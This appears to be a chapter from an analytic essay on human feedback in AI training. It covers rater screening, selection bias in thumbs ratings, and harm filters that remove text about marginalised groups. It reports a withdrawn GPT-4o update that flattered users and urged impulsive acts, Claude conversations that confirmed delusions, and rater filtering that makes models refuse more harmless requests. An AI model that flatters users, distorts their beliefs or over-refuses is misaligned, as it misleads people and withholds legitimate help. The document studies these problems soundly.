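A pass mark for agreement can turn a moderate difference of opinion into a large difference in who gets hired. Suppose candidates must match the designers on at least 15 of 20 test items. Someone who agrees with the designers on about 85% of such items has a 93% chance of passing, while someone who agrees on about 75% has a 62% chance. If the second candidate's views are common in her ethnic group, the test will exclude a disproportionate share of that group even though nobody looked at ethnicity. The DIVE ratings showed that groups do differ in how harmful they find things, though mostly by small amounts. The filter's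 effect is also hidden afterward, because the remaining raters agree with one another more than the applicants did.

### What PluriHarms measured

A fairer check might compare each rater's answers only with her other answers. Researchers can use PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, to see what such a check would do.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed *PLURIHARMS* to study disagreement instead of averaging it away. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write eleven versions of each, at levels ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They then used an algorithm to choose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels, where people are more likely to disagree.

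Li and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, and each person rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children across borders marked the top. Raters were to use their own values for prompts in between. The researchers also recorded each rater's age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and politics, and gave them questionnaires on values, moral judgment and empathy. Because everyone rated every prompt, no rater can look strict merely because they got worse prompts.

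The ratings broadly followed the intended levels of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Traits of the raters explained about 2%, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. Ratings were higher among people who used social media more or had encountered more abuse online, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. Ethnicity did not predict ratings by itself.

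### Consistent raters and strict raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used in RLHF do not express a preference. They start from a finding about opinion surveys, dating back to the 1960s, that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion and may answer differently a few months later.

The clearest evidence of inconsistent rating comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored their own conversations with chatbots, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, but three pairs of prompts make the same request in different words. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's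 safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Three pairs are too few to score individual raters, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes of harm, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each rater, and each theme in which that rater had rated at least five prompts, they calculated:

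inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the same size from all that rater's ratings

A ratio near 0 means the rater scores all the prompts in a theme about the same, while a ratio near 1 means her ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

Less consistent raters found the prompts less harmful. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore makes the labels stricter. A model trained on them would probably refuse more borderline requests, including some from people with harmless reasons for asking.

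The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if the majority rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts, but the paper's appendix suggests a lower figure. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half changed 11% of the labels, and the published figure appears to add the two comparisons together. Even 11% is a lot for a routine cleaning step, although removing half the raters is much harsher than removing a few of the worst. Some borderline labels would also flip if the panels were drawn from a random half of the raters.

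A more serious problem with the ratio is that a wide spread of ratings within a theme may be a sign of careful reading, since the prompts in PluriHarms range from benign to severe by design. A rater who gives 90 to all five prompts about self-harm and 30 to all five about finance has a ratio of 0 and an average rating of 60. Another rater finds three harmless questions and two dangerous requests in each theme, and rates the harmless ones 10 and the dangerous ones 90. Her ratio is slightly above 1 and her average is 42. The filter would drop the second rater, even if she would give the same ratings tomorrow.

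The example also suggests an innocent explanation for the correlation. People who react to a prompt's topic may give similar, high ratings, while people who object only to the worst requests on each topic may give lower, more varied ones. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign that a preference is genuine, but the 13-point gap may partly reflect two reasonable ways of judging harm. The repeated and reworded items are better evidence of instability.

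The ratio has little to do with a rater's background or beliefs. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, being Black was associated with a ratio 0.03 higher and being a woman with a ratio 0.04 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Age, education, income, politics and religion predicted inconsistency no better. Small effects remain possible with so few raters, but a developer who dropped inconsistent raters from this dataset would not mainly be dropping women or members of a minority.

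The filter therefore discounts raters for how they judge rather than who they are. On Fricker's account, this is not testimonial injustice. Anderson's account gives little ground for complaint either, since people in every group seem about equally able to show the steadiness that is taken as a marker of credibility. The filter skews the labels, but it doesn't obviously wrong any group. An individual rater may still have a complaint, depending on what the developer recruited her to do.

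### One dissenting rating in three roles

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, giving evidence about something, and holding authority to decide as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different way of choosing raters and checking their work.

One of the prompts that most divided the PluriHarms raters is a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Suppose five people rate it. Four call it harmless, and the fifth, who has cared for a relative who self-harmed, calls it dangerous.

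If the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, she should answer as they would. Once they have looked at the prompt and found it harmless, they can discard her rating. She suffers no credibility deficit, because they did not ask what she knew about self-harm. But they should look first because, as Coyne points out, the designers may want ratings that track the facts or the community's view, and a rater who knows more than they do may then serve them best by disagreeing.

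Suppose the developer wants to know whether answering the prompt would help people hurt themselves. Assume that the prompt was equally likely to be harmful or harmless before anyone rated it, and that five raters judge it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. If four rate it harmless and one rates it harmful, the probability that it is harmful is 7%. Overruling the dissenter is reasonable, but deleting her rating lowers the figure to 3%, which makes the developer more confident than the evidence justifies.

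Her experience may also make her a better judge than the others. Say that she recognises 90% of harmful prompts while the others recognise only 30%, and that all five wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. The odds that this prompt is harmful are then

(0.9/0.1) × (0.7/0.9)⁴ ≈ 3.3 to 1

or a probability of about 77%. The same four-to-one vote now favours the dissenter, and a developer who drops her as an outlier loses the best evidence on the panel. Dropping her costs nothing only if her answers are unrelated to the truth, as they would be if she clicked at random. In that case the discount is warranted.

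Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, which Coyne considers the right role for most questions of offensiveness. In that role, an objection from one person in five is itself the finding. Gold answers and agreement between raters are poor checks here because the community may be divided, and deleting the dissent would falsely show it as unanimous.

Raters with authority are more like a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer because its members represent the public. A dissenter who loses the vote four to one has no complaint, but if the developer removes her because of how she voted, she and the people she represents lose their voice. Dropping raters for inconsistency may be sensible when they give evidence, but it is also wrong here, because citizens who contradict themselves keep their votes. If the PluriHarms raters had been such a body, keeping only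 the consistent half would have replaced it with a stricter one. The developer could still remove bots and duplicate accounts, because they represent nobody.

Few raters hold this kind of authority. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative sample and, probably, a developer that has agreed to be bound by the result. A company that hires whoever is available on an online marketplace meets neither condition, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it disenfranchises a worker by dropping them. The charge is stronger when a company tells the public that a representative panel set its rules.

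Coyne argues that the role raters should play depends on the question, so a company cannot avoid every complaint by declaring that its raters merely extend its own judgment. A company may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful, but whether a medication dose is correct depends on the facts, and how a chatbot should handle a political controversy calls for public input. He also warns against claiming to rely on outside judgment while screening raters for agreement with the designers, because the company then appears to share a responsibility that it has kept.

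The InstructGPT researchers mostly avoided that fault by stating whose preferences they were using. But they told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne thinks left it unclear whose standard applied. A rater who disagreed with the researchers may have been answering a different question, and the researchers could not tell this from an agreement score. Being open about the raters' role limits what the raters can complain about, but it gives the people affected by the model no say at this stage.

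### Whether disagreement is noise

Discarding dissent does little harm if disagreement between raters is only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues give some support to the view that it is. They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person scored the same exchange twice, at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a misreading and one a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the breakdown is weak evidence of how much of the whole dataset is noise.

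Other results are hard to explain as pure noise. Random errors would tend to cancel out across raters, but the raters with high ratios in PluriHarms lean towards leniency. Disagreement was also greatest for prompts written to be moderately to highly harmful, whereas careless clicking should affect plainly benign prompts just as much. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predict a person's ratings better when adapted to that person's own judgments, which would not happen if the person differed from the average only at random. Part of this improvement may reflect habits in using the scale, such as favoring the top of it, rather than different views about harm.

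Another argument for keeping dissent is philosophical. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue that people's social position affects what they notice, so a varied group of raters should catch errors that a uniform one misses. They give the example of primatologists, who long overlooked the active part females play in primate social hierarchies, until more women entered the field. PluriHarms gives this argument only modest support, because the raters' traits together explain 7% of the variation. The argument could still hold for particular harms, and people may know things that no demographic category captures, as the carer in the example does. Recruiting by demographic quota will miss most of this knowledge, which is a reason to keep individual ratings as well.

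To find out how much of the disagreement is noise, a developer can ask people to rate some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variation in ratings into two parts:

total variance = variance from unstable answers + variance from stable differences between people

Repeating items gives an estimate of how much disagreement comes from raters changing their own answers, and the rest is disagreement that persists when the same people answer again. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job adds 500 ratings and $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with enough other items in between that raters do not answer from memory.

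Repeating items to check raters' consistency does not catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Inconsistency is still a better reason to drop a rater than disagreement with others, because raters who dissent consistently stay in the data. Nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better models, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open.

### What researchers and companies disclose about raters

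Ghafouri and colleagues could check whether inconsistency was related to identity only because Li and colleagues had recorded who the raters were. Many published studies would not allow the same check. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main language technology conferences and one journal in the field. The papers contained 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote text.

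| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited the raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Written guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

The audit also found that papers often leave out raters' demographic backgrounds. Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias reported these somewhat more often, but not consistently. None of the 72 tasks that the team coded by hand recorded the raters' political orientation, and very few recorded where the raters came from.

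A language model extracted the details for the main audit. Its answers matched the hand-coded ones about as closely as two human coders' answers matched each other, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry. The true rates may be lower, because the team searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation or evaluation, and these may describe it more fully than other papers do. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which covers human evaluations of long generated texts, likewise found that papers often leave unclear who made the judgments.

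Reporting improved more slowly after about 2021, even though the field introduced a checklist for authors in 2022. Reporting is also worse when people evaluate a model's output than when they build a dataset. Unfortunately, authors often base their main claims about a model on those evaluations.

Companies disclose less about how they obtain their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure about their leading models of mid-2025. Twelve of the points concern how a company acquired its training data. IBM earned all twelve, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. These scores also cover web crawling and licensed data, so they do not show how open each company is about its raters. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational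 companies, reports that AI developers rarely disclose whether they employ data workers directly or through an intermediary.

IBM could earn its full marks without disclosing who the raters were. Three of the twelve points concern data that people produce for the company, and they cover its main sources, the instructions given, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. None of them covers the raters' age, gender or ethnicity, or the tests they had to pass. An outsider therefore could not tell, even from a perfect disclosure, whether a screening test had removed one group more than another.

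Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive personal details about raters when this is unnecessary or unsafe. A developer could still publish its pass mark and the number of candidates who failed without identifying anyone. If enough candidates volunteered their backgrounds, it could also publish the failure rate for each group.

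## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users

Companies also collect ratings from people they did not recruit. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each answer, and developers use the clicks to judge a model and sometimes to train the next version. Users decide for themselves whether to rate, with no screening test or quota, and few do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 sampled users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated something in about 2% of their roughly 6,300 conversations over nine weeks.

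### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Pollsters can learn a lot from a sample of only a thousand voters if those who answer resemble those who don't. Chatbot ratings don't meet this condition because people mostly rate answers that delighted them or, more often, annoyed them. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

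Suppose a chatbot gives 200,000 answers, of which 90.5% are good. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time, so the 181,000 good answers get 905 thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users rate 5% of the time, so the 19,000 bad answers get 950 thumbs-down. Only about 49% of the ratings are positive, and a company that assumed they were representative of all answers would think its chatbot failed about half the time. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would still give about 49%.

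The distortion follows a simple rule:

odds that a rating is positive = odds that an answer is good × (rating rate of satisfied users ÷ rating rate of dissatisfied users)

In the example, the odds of a good answer are about 9.5 to 1. Users rate good answers at 0.1 times the rate they rate bad ones, so the odds that a rating is a thumbs-up are about 0.95 to 1. A company that knew the ratio of the two rating rates could calculate the share of good answers. But it sees only the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which isn't enough to determine both the share of good answers and the two rating rates. The same 905 thumbs-up and 950 thumbs-down would appear if only half the answers were good and users rated both good and bad answers a little under 1% of the time.

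Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a real deployment in which 34% of ratings were positive but the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. The 83% figure depends on the correction's assumptions, but a gap this large is plausible.

### When one group complains more

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Two groups of 10,000 users might each include 500 people who suffer the same harm. If 10% of those people complain in the first group and 2% in the second, the company receives 50 complaints from the first group and 10 from the second, even though the harm is equally common in both. If the company fixes whatever draws the most complaints, it will mostly serve the first group.

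This is a reporter skew, and it can arise even if the company believes every complaint it gets. Whether the skew wrongs the second group depends partly on why its members don't complain. They may not have noticed the button, or they may stay quiet because they expect complaining to do no good, which would be testimonial smothering.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what an analyst must assume before complaint counts say anything about harm. They define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its rate of reports divided by its rate of harm. Suppose that a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the users, and that its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the ratio for everyone. Then

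group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β/b

In the example, the first group makes up half the users and sends 83% of the complaints, so β is 1.67. Its report-to-incidence ratio is 0.10, against 0.06 overall, so b is also 1.67. The bound is therefore 1, and the complaints are not evidence of extra harm. An analyst who assumed that no group over-reports by more than 25% would set b at 1.25 and wrongly conclude that the first group suffers at least a third more harm than average.

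Dai and colleagues tested their method on mortgage decisions and reports of vaccine side effects, and it identified groups already known to fare worse after processing only a fraction of the original data. But it searches for groups over-represented among the reports. If the chatbot harmed the second group three times as often as the first, that group would still send only 30 complaints, compared with the first group's 50, and the test would not flag it. The method also needs an outside estimate of how readily each group reports harm, because this can't be worked out from the complaints alone.

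### What reweighting can repair

The standard correction for an unbalanced sample is post-stratification. An analyst divides the users into groups, averages the ratings within each group, and combines the averages according to the groups' true sizes:

corrected score = sum over groups of (group's share of all users × group's average rating)

Suppose two groups of users are equally large, but the first supplies 80% of the ratings. If 60% of the first group's ratings are positive and 40% of the second group's are, the raw average is 56% positive. Weighting each group by its size gives 50%.

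The correction assumes that, within each group, the people who rate resemble those who do not. If two groups both behave like the users in the first example, each has 49% positive ratings, and reweighting them gives 49% again. Morandi and Viswanathan show the same failure in a simulation, using conversation topics as their groups. They took 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated more often when dissatisfied. By GPT-4's scores, 62.5% of the answers were good. The estimate from the raw ratings was 26%, and reweighting by topic raised it only to about 36%.

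They got closer, to 55%, by adding assumptions about how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied users do. The 95% interval contained the true value but was wide, from 38% to 72%. The test was also lenient, because they assumed a typical rating rate of 7% for satisfied users, the midpoint of the range they had built into the simulation.

Their claim that any operator can get the necessary facts from its own feedback data seems too optimistic. In the first example, the company would see 950 thumbs-down and 905 thumbs-up, a ratio close to 1, although dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to rate. To learn the real ratio, it would have to choose conversations at random and ask for opinions from users who had not volunteered any.

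Reweighting fails when a group gives no ratings, because there is no average to reweight. The company can leave the group out or assume that its members resemble other users. Morandi and Viswanathan's model makes a weaker form of this assumption by pulling its estimate for any topic with few ratings towards the overall average. This is good practice when the differences between topics are mostly noise. But if a group that gives few ratings has an unusual complaint, the model replaces much of that group's view with everyone else's. Their method also drops conversations that fit no cluster, and in the test it dropped nearly half of the 20,000.

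### Who rates

No published study appears to link records of actual chatbot ratings to users' demographic groups. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports the closest evidence, a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Gender, age and region were not significantly associated with giving thumbs ratings, but people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to give them. Written feedback varied by region, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to give it.

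This is weak evidence that groups rate equally often. Cooper and Zafiroglu sought people who had given feedback, and 84% of their respondents had, so the survey includes few people who had never given feedback, the group that matters most here. Only four respondents were 65 or older, and only nine lived in Asia. The researchers also relied on people's memory of what they had clicked, and did not ask whether one group complains more than another after the same bad answer. They call their results exploratory.

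Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, 27 said they did not know they could, which was the most common reason. Only one was dissatisfied and thought that feedback would change nothing. In this small sample, not knowing about the feedback option seems to explain much more of the silence than smothering does.

Companies could study the question with their own records, but only if they knew who their users were. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, which had collected more than 250,000 preference votes by February 2026. The site requires no account, to make taking part easy and to protect privacy, so nobody can link the votes to groups of users. Before publishing the data, the operators also remove every conversation in which software detects personal information, along with its votes. The removed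 conversations are about 5% of the total and probably include many in which people discussed their own troubles.

Groups also differ in what they use chatbots for. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that, among regular users, the odds of turning to a chatbot for personal and emotional support were about a third lower for men than for women and fell by about a quarter with every ten years of age. Even if everyone rated equally often, younger people and women would supply more of the ratings of these conversations. They would also be more exposed to whatever goes wrong in them.

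### High ratings for risky conversations

People who get a bad answer may not know it, though the examples so far have assumed that they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined such cases. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

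Transcripts seldom reveal what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment:

- Reality distortion: for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion that government agents are following him.
- Value judgment distortion: a user asks who is right in a quarrel, and Claude pronounces her partner "toxic".
- Action distortion: Claude writes a user's romantic messages, and he sends them unchanged.

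One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as those about debugging code. A stronger version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it on every conversation the human hadn't graded severe.

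Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more favorably than conversations about code.

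The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral view and later regretted it, but above the baseline when they had come to hold a false belief. Much of this contrast comes from the definitions. The classifier counted a distorted action or value judgment as having actually happened only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. For a false belief, the user only had to say she was convinced. Still, the result suggests that thumbs ratings reflect this sort of harm mainly after the user has noticed it.

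These ratings are also missing not at random, so the higher share of thumbs-up may not mean that users liked the risky conversations more. Suppose that 80% of users are pleased in both risky and ordinary conversations. If pleased and displeased users rate equally often, 80% of the ratings are positive. If pleased users are twice as likely as displeased users to rate a risky conversation, 89% of the ratings for risky conversations are positive, even though the same 80% of users were pleased. Sharma and colleagues also have no record of how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

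Only the person in a conversation can rate it, so some of the people at risk never get to. The most common subject of reality distortion was what somebody else thinks or feels. For example, if Claude tells a woman that her boyfriend is a narcissist and she leaves him, he cannot rate that conversation.

### What a thumbs-up can mean

Someone whom a chatbot is harming might rate it favourably because they lack a concept for the harm, because they really prefer what it does, or because they are briefly satisfied. A missing concept would make the rating a possible case of hermeneutical injustice, like Carmita Wood's, but few of the examples fit. The man who believes that agents are following him understands what deception is but holds a false belief. Users who regretted sending messages Claude had written could say what was wrong, for example "it wasn't me". The idea fits better when someone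 slowly comes to depend on a chatbot for every decision and feels uneasy but can't say why. Even then, one would have to show that the words are missing because of unequal power and not because the experience is new.

Some users surely want what they get. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and they do not consider deference harmful in itself. Someone who hates writing emails may be glad to let a chatbot write them for the rest of her life. A developer who discarded her thumbs-up because a classifier had marked her as vulnerable would need a good reason for discounting what she says she wants.

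Passing satisfaction best explains the ratings of users who later regretted what they did. They presumably liked the message when Claude wrote it and disliked what followed. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, at least in 2023, which made this kind of regret hard to record. A company could instead ask the same people for a second rating a few weeks later, when passing satisfaction should have faded and only a lasting preference should remain. A false belief may well last that long too, so the second rating would not reveal it. In most cases where users had adopted a false belief, they were still convinced when the conversation ended.

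A developer can believe these users and still protect them. A thumbs-up is good evidence that a person liked the conversation, which she knows better than anyone. It is poor evidence that Claude told her the truth or that her marriage will benefit, so it is a mistake to use her rating to judge either.

A reward model trained on such ratings can learn the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did little to counteract it.

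### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

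The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It does not blame the thumbs data alone, and it published no experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

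Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the users' positive signals, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

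The testers probably deserved more credibility than they received, since OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in this model and had no test for it in its release process. Nothing suggests prejudice against the testers, so this is not testimonial injustice as Fricker (2007) defines it. OpenAI seems instead to have followed a rule of trusting quantitative evidence.

The case also suggests that users' judgments shouldn't always be preferred to insiders'. In the DIVE study, raters trained in safety policy passed many biased images that a varied pool of ordinary people found harmful. Here, trained insiders sensed a problem that wasn't visible in users' favorable average ratings.

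A small trial is especially likely to miss rare harms. If severe reality distortion potential were as common as it was in Claude conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations would contain about 76 cases. If users rated 2% of those cases, the company would have only one or two ratings, which might well be thumbs-up.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it added that concerns about a model's behaviour can now block a release even when user trials look good. User feedback also helped expose the fault, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend.

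### Complaints in words

Users often say what is wrong in their next message without clicking a rating button. *Reading Between the Lines* describes software that estimates users' satisfaction from the mood of what they type. It could assess about 67% of the Cider Chat conversations, while 2% had thumbs ratings. The software picks up many complaints from users who left no rating, but it cannot detect a harm that the user is happy about.

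Written complaints also contain information that a chatbot may be unable to work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two models to improve answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the complaint and 89% of the time with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

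The researchers then took the cases in which only the model that saw the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are rough, because the automated check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human's view. In a cleaner test, using errors the researchers had planted, the judge did better but still failed to prefer the larger model's corrected answer 45% of the time. A developer who relies on such a judge to decide which complaints to use may discard useful ones.

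Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already set aside complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. A model judged that only 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone. The rule makes sense for improving an answer that everybody will see. Applied to reports of harm, it could also remove objections that matter only to a minority, such as a complaint about a word that is an insult in one country but harmless elsewhere.

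## Automated filters that remove text about marginalised groups

People who report abuse often have to quote it. A woman might write online that two men shouted "dykes" at her and her girlfriend all the way to the station. That word is on a version of Hatebase, a list of slurs and other hateful terms. A filter built on the list flags every sentence that contains a listed term, so it treats her account the same way as the abuse. Her account can then be removed even if nobody disbelieves her.

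Developers filter text at two points. Before training, they use a filter to delete sentences or whole documents from the web text that a model will learn from. The people who wrote the deleted text usually never find out. Once the model is in use, a guardrail, often another language model, checks users' messages and the model's answers against a list of harms, and the product blocks any that the guardrail labels unsafe. Platforms also buy moderation services that screen posts in much the same way.

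Some filters are word lists, which ignore context. Others are classifiers that learn from texts people have rated, and they can pick up the raters' mistakes. In an experiment reported by the Allen School (2019), the University of Washington's computer science school, online workers called 55% of a set of tweets offensive when they saw only the text, which is usually all a classifier gets. The figure fell to 44% when they also knew the writer's dialect and race.

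Outsiders can rarely check a company's own filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for ten models, including GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harm. Researchers therefore test the filters that developers have published.

### Training filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were two word lists (Hatebase and a list of mostly sexual terms from the picture agency Shutterstock) and two classifiers (HateBERT and one from the Dolma training dataset). The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, from academic research. The study compared how often each system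 flagged sentences that mention a gender or a part of the world.

| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
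| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The pattern is less general than the paper's summary suggests. The other three filters flagged mentions of men and women about equally often, and mentions of transgender people no more often than those of cisgender people. Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

Nor do the figures mean that the Shutterstock list would delete 61% of all web text about women. According to the paper, they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. (Even this can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%, and they would have to reach at least 100%.)

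Restricting the sample to flagged sentences can create an apparent gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a word list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags another 100 about the first group but only 20 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50% for the first group and 83% for the second, even though it flagged the same share of all sentences about each group.

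Unrestricted data support the finding for women. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the Shutterstock list to web sentences that name people. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from former colonies and from ethnic minorities in the West, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, removed only about 0.1% of mentions in each group. The Western women whom the harm filters removed most were pornographic actors. Part of the gap therefore probably arises because pornography, which the list is partly meant to exclude, names more women than men.

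Neither study gives unrestricted figures for transgender people or Central Americans. The 99% rate for Central America looks odd, since Hatebase flagged just 0.2% of the same sentences. Many of those sentences may come from a few similar pages, perhaps pornographic ones. The researchers entered the web sentences into the guardrails as if a user had typed them, so the guardrail figures don't show how often a guardrail would block a model's answers.

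### How two interns judged the flagged text

To check whether the flags were justified, Stranisci and colleagues asked two of the project's interns, a man and a woman who were undergraduate linguistics students, to judge 500 sentences. The interns would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sexual pleasure.

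Two interns are a very small panel for a question on which the DIVE raters disagreed so much. One was a woman, but the paper does not report whether either was transgender or Central American. The researchers also deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Anyone judging those sentences has to disagree with at least one system, so the percentages don't apply to flagged text in general.

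Even a fairly accurate filter mostly flags harmless text when abuse is rare. If 2% of 10,000 sentences about a group are abusive, and a filter flags 90% of the abusive ones and 5% of the rest, it flags 180 abusive sentences and 490 harmless ones. This means 73% of the flagged sentences are harmless.

The systems seem to have done worse than that here. The interns agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.46, which implies that each would have removed roughly a sixth of all the sentences. They would have removed only about a tenth of the flagged ones. The choice of sentences may explain some of this difference, but the flags were at best a weak guide to what the interns considered harmful.

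The interns' reasons for keeping sentences also show that little of this text consisted of people's own reports of harm. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information and 54 for their political viewpoint, but only 16 as first-person testimony. The audit mainly measured what happens to text about a group, and outsiders may have written much of that text.

### Commercial moderation services

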